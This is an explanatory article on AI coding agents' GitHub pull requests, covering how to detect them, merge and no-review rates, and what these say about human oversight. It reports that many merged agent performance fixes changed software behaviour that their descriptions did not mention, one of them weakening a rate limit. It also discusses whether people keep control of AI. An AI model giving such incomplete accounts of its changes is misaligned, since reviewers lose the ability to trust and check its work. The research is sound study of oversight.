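# AI-authored pull requests and code merged without human review

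## What a pull request records, and why unreviewed merges matter

A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a software project, which its author opens so that others can check them before they enter the project's code. On GitHub, a widely used website for storing and developing code, each pull request leaves a dated record of who proposed, commented on and approved the changes. Since about 2025, AI coding agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks described in ordinary language) have been opening pull requests in large numbers. These records can only partly show how much agent-written code is merged, or accepted into the shared code, without human review, because they include what people did on the website but not what they read.

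### From branch to deployment

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong postage on parcels to islands. Its code is kept in a repository, which stores the project's files and their history, and the version customers use comes from the main branch. To correct the postage, a developer starts a new branch, a separate line of work where edits don't affect anyone else, and saves the edits there as commits. Each commit stores a set of edits with a message, a time and an author's name.

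With code completion, an older kind of AI help, the developer still does all of this. The tool suggests the next few lines in the editor, and the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion and commits the result. An agent takes over the whole sequence. Given an instruction such as "fix the postage for islands", it finds the right files, edits them, runs the tests and commits the work, and it can also open the pull request.

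GitHub's documentation page *Pull requests* says that a pull request shows reviewers the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the "diff", which shows what the change adds and removes. An author can share unfinished work by opening the pull request as a draft. Nobody can merge a draft, and GitHub does not automatically ask the code's owners (the people the project has named as responsible for those files) to review it until it is marked "ready for review".

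Automated tests run on the proposed change. One test might calculate the price of sending an imaginary parcel to an island and compare it with the correct price. If the test fails, an agent can read the error message, edit the code again and push another commit. It may repeat this several times before a person looks at the change.

A reviewer then has three choices, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*: "comment" leaves general feedback, "request changes" names problems for the author to fix before merging, and "approve" signals that the change is ready to merge. Anyone who can read the repository can submit a review, so an approval on a public project may come from someone with no authority over the code.

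The agent that wrote a change can answer review comments with new commits, another agent may act as reviewer, and people use comments to give either agent instructions. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined agents' pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset first described in 2025. In the dataset's popular repositories, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on those pull requests. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check. A human comment on a pull request is therefore weak evidence that a human judged the code.

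Administrators can use branch protection to block merges into the main branch until a pull request has a set number of approvals and has passed its tests, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. A team can also have a pull request merge automatically once it meets every condition. The merge combines the new commits with the main branch. A pull request can also end without a merge. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes authors closing pull requests that are no longer needed or that another branch has made redundant.

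Deployment comes last, when the new version goes onto the shop's servers and islanders start paying the right postage. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, so the merge is the last point at which a person can stop the change.

### Code review before agents

In the 1970s, code review meant formal inspections, which were long meetings where a group went through code line by line. Today, one or two colleagues look at a diff in a web tool when they have time.

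In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird reported that 44% of the 873 programmers and testers they surveyed at Microsoft ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they sorted by hand concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and just five comments concerned security. Twice as many comments proposed tidier or more readable code as concerned defects. Reviewers found understanding the change the hardest part of review, and finding defects required more understanding than any other review task.

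Other benefits were harder to count. Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that they learned the code by reading each other's changes, and managers wanted to make sure that nobody on the team could change the product in secret. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues report that, according to one of Google's first employees, the company introduced review chiefly to make developers write code that others could understand. Google also expected review to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code.

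Review also establishes who is responsible for a change. Google's published handbook chapter on code review describes the main goal as getting another engineer to consent to the change. An owner of that part of the code must also approve it, unless the author is one. Well before coding agents existed, Google applied the same rule to large batches of edits generated by scripts, which people still reviewed. For low-risk batches, the reviewers were designated people with approval rights over the entire codebase.

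Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change touched 24 lines, had one reviewer and got through review in under four hours. Pull requests on GitHub were about as small, and *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites an analysis with a median of 20 changed lines. Approval took longer elsewhere than at Google, with medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours at AMD, Chrome OS and three Microsoft products, according to earlier work that Sadowski and colleagues cite. Google's tool logged every diff that a developer opened, so Sadowski and colleagues could also estimate that the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week on review. Researchers can't make this estimate from GitHub's public record.

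Engineers at Google chose their own reviewers, and *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) counts it as a benefit that they could send simple changes to less thorough colleagues. *How Google takes the pain out of code reviews*, from Engineer's Codex, quotes an account in which most changes at the company are small, have one reviewer, and receive no comments beyond the authorisation to commit.

So people were approving changes without comment before agents existed, and a finding about agents means little without a comparable figure for people. Sadowski and colleagues left out changes with no reviewer, so their data can't show what share of changes went unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that share for a sample of public GitHub projects. About 14% of the merged pull requests that people wrote had no human review, and that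 share held steady. For agents, the share was over 50% in mid-2025 but had fallen towards the human level by early 2026, so the 50% figure is out of date for this sample.

The human baseline also depends heavily on the definition used. Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories and found visible human participation in 30.1% and 30.8% of them, respectively. That leaves about 69% of people's pull requests without a visible human reviewer, five times the figure from Agarwal and colleagues. But Duma and colleagues did not restrict their count to merged pull requests, and they classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have approved it silently. By that rule, most of the Google changes in the account above would count as unreviewed. The comparison between agents and people within each study is more informative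 than either level alone.

### Four quantities

Claims about AI and code slide easily between four different things:

- the share of code that AI wrote, which is what companies usually announce;
- the share of pull requests that AI agents opened;
- the no-review rate, meaning the share of merged pull requests with no recorded human review;
- the share of merged changes on which no person decided, because a rule or an AI reviewer accepted the change and software merged it.

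These measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a small team merges 100 pull requests in March, containing 10,000 new lines in total. AI wrote 9,000 of those lines, some through agents and some through tools in the developers' editors. Agents opened 60 of the pull requests and developers opened 40. A colleague left a review or comment on 80 of them. For the other 20, a developer read the diff, was satisfied, and merged it without writing anything. A person therefore decided on every change, even though AI wrote 90% of the new code.

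April is identical, except that the team now lets software merge those 20 pull requests as soon as the tests pass, without anyone reviewing them.

| Quantity | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written by AI | 90% | 90% |
| Pull requests opened by AI agents | 60% | 60% |
| Merged with no recorded human review | 20% | 20% |
| Merged with no person deciding | 0% | 20% |

The three figures that are easier to collect did not change between the two months, even though something important happened. The share of changes merged without a person deciding to merge them can also be higher than the no-review rate, because a pull request counts as having a recorded human review if someone leaves a question on it and software then merges it anyway.

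### Why it matters whether a person decided

A person who decides on a merge can refuse it, and colleagues can later ask that person why they allowed it. When nobody makes that decision, the change also loses most of the other benefits of review. No second person learns the code, nobody has agreed to the change, and any fault the tests miss gets merged. The time saved probably justifies this for a spelling correction on a help page, but a team would want a very good reason to merge password-checking code this way.

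The share of merges that no person decides also bears on a wider argument about whether people will keep control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe today's AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it that way. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term includes technologies with large effects. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, and they see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. If they are right, institutions such as code ownership and required approval should adapt, and people should continue to decide on the changes that matter. A rising share of merges that no person decides would be one measurable sign against their view, but not a conclusive one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can have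 effective control without approving every action by hand, provided that limited permissions, monitoring and tested responses still let them constrain the system when conditions change.

The opposing essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It also rejects the idea that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs. Someone who holds that view would take little comfort if the share of unreviewed merges were zero, because people might keep pressing the merge button long after they had lost the ability to judge what they were merging. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes this problem in a far graver setting, where military officers approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds without examining how the system had classified the target. An approval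 from a reviewer who has stopped reading is harder to detect than automatic merging, because it looks like any other approval, whereas automatic merging leaves a setting that someone can find and question.

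## Finding the pull requests that agents wrote

To measure how much agent-written code enters a project without review, researchers first have to find the pull requests that agents wrote. GitHub has no field that reliably records whether an agent wrote a pull request, so researchers look for signs of one in the account that opened it, its branch name, its commits and its description. They can't identify every agent from any one of these, so they usually check all four and then read a sample of the results by hand.

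### Four marks to look for

The best place to start is the account that opened the pull request, because a match with an agent's account is almost never wrong. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) lists three agents that open pull requests from their own bot accounts: GitHub's Copilot, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and usually Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, use the account of whoever is running them. The difference comes from how people start each agent. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) that a project's maintainers assign Copilot a GitHub issue (a bug report or request), and it opens the pull request itself. Developers run Claude Code, Codex and Cursor directly, for example from an editor or a terminal.

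Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for signs of agents and checked 495 matches by hand. All 184 bot-account matches they checked were correct. But searching by bot account misses nearly all Claude Code commits. In their October 2025 data, only 28,154 of the 850,157 Claude Code commits they identified, or 3.3%, were made under Claude's own account.

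Researchers who check accounts also need to set aside ordinary bots, such as Dependabot, which proposes routine updates to the outside code a project uses. *Who Said CVE?* (2026) identifies these bots with three tests: whether GitHub tags the account as a bot, whether the username contains "bot", and whether the account is on a list of 385 known bots. The first two tests would also flag Devin's account, so it makes sense to pick out the AI agents before applying them.

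Branch names can also show that an agent wrote a pull request. An agent that creates its own branch often starts the name with the product's name, such as "codex/" or "copilot/". This is the main way to find pull requests by Codex, but it doesn't work if a developer named the branch.

Claude Code is easier to find through commit trailers, which are lines at the end of a commit message. By default, it adds a trailer that names Claude as a co-author. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for both kinds of mark on 20 October 2025. The table gives their approximate counts, using the most common commit signature for each agent.

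| Agent | Branch-name matches | Commit-signature matches |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,100,000 | 305 |
| Copilot | 338,000 | 190,000 |
| Cursor | 209,000 | 206,000 |
| Devin | 49,800 | 14,800 |
| Claude Code | 20,700 | 2,700,000 |

Codex would have seemed about a hundred times as active as Claude Code in a search of branch names alone, and almost unused in a search of commits alone.

Trailers can also disappear. Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can remove the agent's name from the main branch. Searching the original commits in the pull request is safer.

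The last mark is text in the description. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) used the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" to find 797 pull requests from 24 February to 30 April 2025, in repositories with at least 10 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). Developers can delete the phrase. Searching for the word "Claude" alone would find more pull requests, but some would only mention the agent.

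*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) combines these marks. Its procedure checks the branch, labels and author of each pull request, then checks the commit authors and co-authors only if none of those match. Of 336,041 merged pull requests containing Java code, it classed 115,771 as supported by at least one of the five agents under study. Only 373 of those matched more than one agent.

Configuration files are less useful for identifying agents' pull requests. A CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Claude Code, shows that someone has set up the agent in a project, but not which pull requests the agent wrote. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects in their April 2026 data, and only 63.6% of those also had a commit with Claude's mark.

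### Checking a sample by hand

The hand check should cover each mark separately, because error rates differ between marks. When Khosravani and Mockus checked matches based on commit messages, 75% were correct in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data. Some of their false matches on author names were people named Claude. A correct match doesn't mean that the agent worked alone, since in seven of 146 correct commit-message matches, a person had written the commit and credited an agent with helping.

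Checking a sample of the pull requests that matched nothing is just as important, because the comparison with people depends on it. Duma and colleagues found that some pull requests labelled as human in their source data came from machines. They searched for "[bot]" in usernames and for the names of AI tools in descriptions, inspected the matches by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests, nearly one for every five of the 5,574 human pull requests they then analysed. The 1,044 include pull requests from ordinary bots as well as AI agents, so the number is not a count of agent pull requests mislabelled as human.

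*Reviewing Beyond the Change* counts a pull request as human only if an ordinary user account opened it and its title, description and branch carry no AI marker. It leaves out pull requests that fit neither the human nor the agent group.

### The main public sources

Most academic studies of agents' pull requests use the AIDev dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built the first version in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, using one GitHub search per agent. They identified Codex and Cursor by branch name, Copilot by branch name and account name, Devin by its bot account, and Claude Code by the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

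The first version of the AIDev dataset had 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version, with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and a cutoff of 1 August 2025. Only a subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, has the reviews, comments and detailed commit data needed to study review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that the pull requests in this subset date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. The dataset therefore covers the agents of 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

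The mix of agents is also out of date. Codex accounts for 814,522 of the pull requests in the full dataset, or 87%, and Claude Code for 5,137, so an average across AIDev mostly reflects how people used Codex in the summer of 2025. In the subset, Siddiq and colleagues count 21,799 from Codex and 459 from Claude Code. Claude Code was already hard to find in this way at the time. Khosravani and Mockus found its commits in 7,102 repositories over the period AIDev covers, and 79% of those were missing from AIDev's Claude Code data.

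Three other projects were set up to follow agents continuously:

- LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild* collects all public pull requests opened on GitHub since 15 May 2025, with hourly updates. LogicStar publishes its rule for each agent. It recognises Claude Code when Claude is the author of the first commit or the branch starts with "claude/", which misses many cases where Claude is only a co-author.
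- PRarena runs public GitHub searches every three hours and links to them, so that anyone can repeat the count. A late-2025 summary, SourcePulse's *PRarena*, lists 1,543,792 Codex pull requests that were ready for review, 134,850 from Copilot and 92,448 from Cursor.
- Amplifying publishes daily and weekly counts of agents' pull requests. It keeps its exact searches private, but Amplifying's *Methodology* explains which counts are exact and which are estimates. Counts from bot accounts are exact. Counts that depend on an agent declaring its work can vary by 30 to 40% from one measurement to the next.

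These sources are only partly independent. Li and colleagues adapted their AIDev searches from PRarena's, and LogicStar uses the same branch names for Codex, Copilot and Cursor. If all three give similar counts of Codex pull requests, that is weak evidence that the count is complete, because they could all be missing the same ones.

### Recent volumes, and why they disagree

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* reports that 21% of a sample of public pull requests carried an agent's mark at the end of October 2026. The November edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* gives the sample size as 1,805. The December edition reports that 17.8% of 1,990 pull requests carried a mark, with the latest sample taken on 29 November.

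The samples probably cover too little time to show that agents' share fell in November. Each sample consists of roughly the most recent 1,000 public pull requests, and the December figure combines two of them. Amplifying also estimates that 1.9 million pull requests carried Claude Code's mark in the week of 23 November, and that the mark appears on about 17.5% of all public pull requests. Those numbers imply that developers and their tools open roughly 1,000 public pull requests a minute. The December share would then rest on about two minutes of activity, and the time of day could easily change it by a few percentage points.

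For October, the same edition reports both a share of about a fifth and a much higher one, 30.1% of pull requests across 32 programming languages. The higher figure covers the whole month, but it leaves out projects in other languages and relies on the less stable search estimates.

The share of pull requests attributed to agents also depends heavily on whether ordinary bots are counted. A copy of LogicStar's dashboard stored in May 2026 lists about 2.9 million pull requests from agents, 13.7 million from ordinary bots and 20.9 million from people. Agents opened 7.8% of the total, or 12.2% if ordinary bots are excluded. These counts are probably older than the copy. Those for Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code are all slightly below what Robbes and colleagues found by branch name on 20 October 2025, so the dashboard's data seem to date from around then.

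Some trackers, such as *Agentic Much?* (2026), measure adoption by project instead of counting pull requests. Amplifying summarises its result as adoption by 22 to 29% of active, established projects between January 2025 and February 2026. A project may count as an adopter even if its developers wrote nearly all of its pull requests themselves.

Markers also change without warning. Amplifying's *Who Owns The Agents* notes that the marker it used for Codex stopped appearing in November 2025, which made Codex's output look smaller than it was. Anyone relying on that marker might have reported that developers were abandoning Codex. Amplifying later found a replacement.

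Something similar may have happened a year later. In Amplifying's figures, Copilot's agent went from 12,966 pull requests a week in late October 2026 to 170 in the week of 23 November, and Jules went from 27,021 to 9. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real because it counts that agent's bot activity exactly, but an exact count would still miss pull requests that no longer carry the agent's mark. It would also be quite a coincidence for two competing companies' agents to nearly vanish in the same few weeks, so a change in the marks or in GitHub's search seems more likely.

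### Silent agents in infrastructure code

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much depends on the choice of marks. It studies infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access permissions, and labels 349,156 pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026.

They classed an agent as "disclosed" if its own account had opened the pull request or if the pull request's metadata carried its signature. They then searched every commit in the remaining pull requests for 14 kinds of trace, including co-author trailers, "Generated with" lines and agents' email addresses. If at least one commit matched, they classed the agent as "silent". They labelled the pull requests still left as ordinary automation if GitHub lists the account as a bot, and as human otherwise.

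This method found 27,842 pull requests from silent agents and 10,779 from disclosed ones. Without the search through commits, Barrak and colleagues would have found only 28% of the agent pull requests they identified. They would also have missed the continued growth in agent pull requests, which came from silent agents. Disclosed agents opened between about 700 and 1,300 a month from June 2025 onwards, with no lasting growth. In May 2026 the two groups together opened 8,057 of about 35,400 infrastructure pull requests, or 23%.

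"Silent" is a slightly misleading name, because these agents did leave marks in their commits. This method would class an agent's pull request with no visible marks anywhere as human-written, so the silent-agent counts are minimums.

A simple comparison of the study's merge rates can also be misleading. The merge rate was 78.9% for people's pull requests and 87.4% for silent agents', a gap of 8.5 points. The gap shrank to 6.2 points after Barrak and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the infrastructure tool and the month. When they also compared pull requests within the same repository, silent agents' pull requests were 4.0 points less likely to be merged than people's.

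An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose project A merges 90% of people's pull requests and 85% of agents', while the stricter project B merges 60% and 55%. People open 100 pull requests in each project, and 150 of the 200 get merged, or 75%. Agents open 180 in project A and only 20 in project B, and 164 get merged, or 82%. Agents do worse in each project but better overall because they do most of their work in the project that merges more. The real data fit this explanation, since repositories with silent agents merged 86.2% of people's own pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

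Copilot's merge rate was 86.6% when a developer pushed its commits and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. The gap may exist because developers discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them. A study that looks only for pull requests from Copilot's bot account would miss the group with the higher merge rate.

### Correcting for missed pull requests

Estimating the true share of agent pull requests from the marked share requires knowing the precision (the proportion of marked pull requests that agents wrote) and the recall (the proportion of agent pull requests that are marked).

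True share = marked share × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the markers behind Amplifying's 21% catch 70% of agents' pull requests, a figure invented for this example, and never match a person's by mistake. Out of 1,000 pull requests, 210 would be marked. Dividing 210 by 0.7 gives 300 agent pull requests, so the true share would be 30%, and agents would have written 90 of the 790 unmarked ones.

The estimate depends heavily on the invented recall figure. If the markers catch 90% of agent-written pull requests, the true share is about 23%, and if they catch only 50%, it is 42%. False matches lower the estimate. If recall is 70% but a person wrote one in ten of the marked pull requests, the true share falls to 27%.

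Researchers can't calculate recall from public data. Khosravani and Mockus could measure how many commits one marker missed compared with several, but not how many agent-written commits had no marker at all. A company can estimate recall by taking a set of pull requests it knows came from agents, perhaps from the agents' usage logs, and checking how many it can find with its markers.

Correcting the count of agent pull requests doesn't correct their no-review rate, because people may treat unmarked pull requests differently from marked ones. The hidden pull requests also distort the human baseline. Suppose all 1,000 pull requests in the example were merged, and those written by people had a no-review rate of 14%, as in the sample that Agarwal and colleagues studied. If the 90 hidden agent pull requests had a rate of 50%, another invented number, the pull requests that appear to be human-written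 would have a combined rate of 18%. The gap between agents and people would then appear smaller than it was.

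## Computing a merge rate and reading it

Researchers usually start analyzing a set of agents' pull requests by computing the merge rate, the share that were merged. A high rate alone doesn't show that the agent's work is good or that nobody is checking it, though readers tend to draw one of these conclusions. The rate can also change by almost 30 percentage points depending on what the researcher divides by.

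### Three ways to divide

Researchers can divide the number of merged pull requests by the number of:

- pull requests opened;
- pull requests ready for review, which leaves out drafts;
- pull requests closed, which covers both merges and rejections (pull requests closed without a merge).

Dividing merged pull requests by all those opened includes every attempt, but it counts undecided ones, such as a pull request opened this morning, as failures. LogicStar divides by closed pull requests instead, reasoning that an open one is either still under review or forgotten, and neither shows success or failure. But a project can then ignore agents' pull requests for months without lowering their merge rate, as long as nobody closes them.

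Dividing by closed pull requests also gives too high a rate for recent work, because people merge faster than they reject. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster. The median time from opening was 1.2 hours for a merge and 24.3 hours for a rejection. Developers merged 57% overall, but the study's figures imply a merge rate of about 74% among pull requests closed within an hour. Anyone comparing a recent month with an older one should record every pull request's outcome at the same age, such as 30 days after opening.

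Dividing merges by the number of pull requests marked ready for review suits agents that open a draft before doing the work. Suppose an agent opens 100 drafts. Developers mark 70 of them as ready, then merge 60, reject five and leave five open. They close another 10 as drafts and never touch the last 20. The merge rate is 60% of those opened, 80% of those merged or closed, and 86% of those marked ready. The 86% covers only the work that someone judged worth reviewing.

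The copy of LogicStar's dashboard stored in May 2026 has no figures for pull requests ready for review, but it has the figures needed to compute the other two rates. Its counts seem to date from about October 2025.

| Author | Opened | Closed | Merged | Merged ÷ closed | Merged ÷ opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20,900,208 | 18,631,080 | 14,968,717 | 80.3% | 71.6% |
| Codex | 2,079,554 | 1,928,476 | 1,800,742 | 93.4% | 86.6% |
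| Copilot | 320,077 | 258,260 | 199,988 | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| Cursor | 204,823 | 134,423 | 112,562 | 83.7% | 55.0% |
| Devin | 24,337 | 20,354 | 15,080 | 74.1% | 62.0% |
| Claude Code | 17,009 | 15,197 | 13,270 | 87.3% | 78.0% |

Cursor ranks above people, Copilot and Devin on the first rate but last on the second, because about a third of its pull requests were still open.

The open pull requests also limit where each rate can end up. The final rate for people's pull requests will be 71.6% if developers merge none of the open ones and 82.5% if they merge them all. Codex would finish between 86.6% and 93.9%, so its lead over people doesn't depend on the choice of base. Copilot would finish between 62.5% and 81.8%, which overlaps with the range for people, so we can't tell from these counts which of the two is higher.

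### Why the rates don't rank agents

LogicStar warns against using merge rates to judge an agent's quality, because people get involved at different stages depending on the agent. Codex opens a pull request only after its user has approved the work, whereas Copilot opens a draft straight away.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and do acceptable work on 60. The first agent's users review the results privately, discard 35, open pull requests for the other 65 and merge 60, for a merge rate of 92%. The second agent opens all 100 pull requests in public, and its users merge 60, for a rate of 60%. The agents are equally good and their users rejected the same amount of work, but the first has a higher merge rate because its users discarded 35 of its 40 failures before opening pull requests.

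The kind of project also matters. In LogicStar's data, developers used Codex mostly in repositories with 10 stars or fewer, and agents' merge rates fell considerably in more popular repositories, while people's rates held steadier. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev's subset of repositories with more than 100 stars, which ends in July 2025. Developers there had merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests and 43.0% of Copilot's, both lower than in LogicStar's broader data. The average across the five agents was 71.5%, but it would have been 51% without Codex, which opened 65% of the pull requests.

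Developers also merge pull requests for some tasks more often than for others. Ehsani and colleagues found merge rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance work. Bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and only 20% of Codex's, which lowers Copilot's overall merge rate relative to Codex's. But the difference in tasks explains little of the gap between them, since developers merged 82% of Codex's bug fixes and 42% of Copilot's.

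Unmerged pull requests also tended to change more lines, touch more files and fail more automated checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. An agent that people trust with large, difficult changes could easily have a lower merge rate than a weaker agent that mostly corrects help pages.

### Agents and people in the same repositories

Comparing agents with people in the same repositories removes some of these differences. Qi and colleagues collected the pull requests opened between January and June 2025 in five projects that received many from both agents and people: Airbyte, Cal.com, CrewAI, Liam and Onlook. After removing pull requests from ordinary bots and AI-written ones that looked human, they had 1,059 from agents, almost all from Devin, and 953 from people. The merge rate was 41% for agents and 80% for people.

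To find where the gap arose, they then looked at approvals from any account other than the one that opened the pull request. The table gives their percentages as counts.

| For every 100 pull requests opened | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| With another account's approval | 35 | 53 |
| … and merged | 33 | 51 |
| Without another account's approval | 65 | 47 |
| … and merged | 8 | 29 |
| Merged in total | 41 | 80 |

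Approvals account for 18 points of the 39-point gap in merge rates. The other 21 come from pull requests without approval from anyone other than the author. People could merge their own pull requests, which Devin could not, and they did so in 88% of the unapproved human merges. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the gap disappears, with merge rates of 39% for agents and 35% for people.

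Among pull requests that another account had approved, 95% of agents' and 96% of people's were merged. Approving a pull request already means accepting it, so a merge nearly always follows, whoever wrote the code. The similar rates therefore don't show that the approved work was equally good. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of 358 closed performance fixes, where the merge rates were 40% for agents and 79% for people overall, but 95% and 94% after approval.

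A pull request's code sometimes has little effect on whether it is merged. At CrewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to the pull request's description, duplicated some of the text sent to a language model. Two minutes later, a maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

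### Why agents' pull requests go unmerged

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests from the five agents and sorted them by the main reason for rejection. Of these, 228 (38%) closed without meaningful human involvement, 142 (about 24%) duplicated work in another pull request, and 99 (17%) failed the project's build or tests. The researchers could no longer open 38 of the pull requests.

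Only 34 pull requests, or about 6%, failed because the code was incorrect or incomplete in some other way. Maintainers rejected another 24 because they didn't want the feature or found the change excessive, and one complained that there was too much to review.

A duplicate isn't necessarily a failure by the agent. If a developer asks for three versions of a fix and merges the best one, the agent has solved the problem but has a merge rate of 33%.

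Qi and colleagues read 480 rejected performance fixes and found no stated reason for rejection in 61% of them. 37% closed within a day without any human comment. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%, even though the changes were meant to make something faster.

Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, so some of the rejections weren't human decisions. It closed 37 of the performance fixes this way, and no person had written anything on 26 of them. Devin's merge rate of 30% in this study, the lowest of the six agents, therefore partly measures how often people ignored its pull requests.

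### From merge rates to oversight

A project can review its agents' pull requests carefully and still merge 95% of them, or merge only 40% with little review. An invented example shows how.

In team A, a developer gives an agent 100 tasks, tests every result, discards 40 and opens pull requests for the other 60. A colleague then reviews those line by line, asks for corrections, rejects three and merges 57. The merge rate is 95%, and two people have examined all the merged code.

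Team B's agent opens a pull request for each of 100 tasks. Without anyone reading the code, software merges the 40 that pass the tests and closes the rest after a week. The merge rate is 40%.

Real projects also show that a lower merge rate doesn't necessarily mean stricter checks. Among the performance fixes, Cursor had a merge rate of 42% and Codex 73%, but the person who had run the agent made 95% of the merges for Cursor, compared with 81% for Codex.

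The assumption does sometimes hold. At Airbyte, 152 of the 162 human pull requests (94%) were merged, although another account had approved only 17 of them. But this shows in the approval records and not in the merge rate, which would have been the same if colleagues had approved every pull request.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the same account opened and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. They warn that letting the same entity, especially an AI agent, write and merge code may limit independent oversight. The concern is reasonable, but the 77.5% doesn't measure how often agents merged their own work. The study used the same agent pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues, and Codex accounts for 75% of the merges among them. Because Codex works through its user's account, most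 of these merges were probably by people accepting work from an agent they had run themselves.

A user who merges their own agent's work may have read the code closely before opening the pull request, or may not have read it at all. The speed of many merges gives some reason to doubt that users read the code closely. Qi and colleagues found 306 performance fixes that the agent's user had merged. Users merged 209 of these within an hour, and 97% of those fast merges had no written human comment. In one of them, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, took four minutes to merge a 19-line fix from Codex. The fix was supposed to save the results of a calculation for reuse, but it never set a value needed to recognise the saved results, so the calculation still ran every time.

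Heavily discussed pull requests don't have a predictable merge rate either. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for people's pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. Ehsani and colleagues studied the same agent pull requests and found no significant link between the number of review comments and the outcome. The two studies used different statistical models, and a relationship that appears in only one of them is too unreliable to use as a measure of oversight.

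### From merge rates to the quality of the code

A merge rate is also a weak guide to code quality. In the performance fixes, the best predictor of a merge was the share of earlier agent pull requests that the repository's developers had merged. The merge rate was 33% where that share was at most 40%, and 84% where it was more than 90%. Qi and colleagues detected no difference in merge rates between fixes with and without tests.

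The code had some effect on which fixes were merged. Merged fixes were more likely than rejected ones to replace existing code, with deletions making up 26% of their changed lines, compared with 15%. Qi and colleagues also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with a merged and a rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Without seeing the outcomes, the model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs. Its training data may have included some of these public pull requests, but the result suggests that maintainers weren't choosing at random.

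Qi and colleagues tested whether 30 merged fixes worked by building the software before and after each one and timing both versions. Eighteen delivered the speedup the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One of these altered a limit on how often each client could send requests, and it let blocked clients back in when more than 1,024 clients were active.

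The 30 fixes aren't a random sample, because Qi and colleagues chose ones they could build and time reliably. They also reran 23 rejected fixes, and only six of the claimed improvements held up. But they tested the rejected fixes less thoroughly, so the two results can't show how well maintainers tell good fixes from bad ones.

Benchmarks measure an agent's ability more cleanly, since every model attempts the same tasks and nobody can hide the failures. SWE-bench, for example, uses automated tests to grade fixes for real GitHub issues. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed those tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result doesn't describe current models or how most teams work with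 them.

Cognition, the company that makes Devin, published a more recent benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0*, on 27 October 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set the criteria for a change they would accept. A solution has to work correctly, fit the project's conventions, and cover things that the instructions leave out. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the code, the model should fix both.

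The best score at launch was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5, which had scored 54.6% on the easier previous version. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

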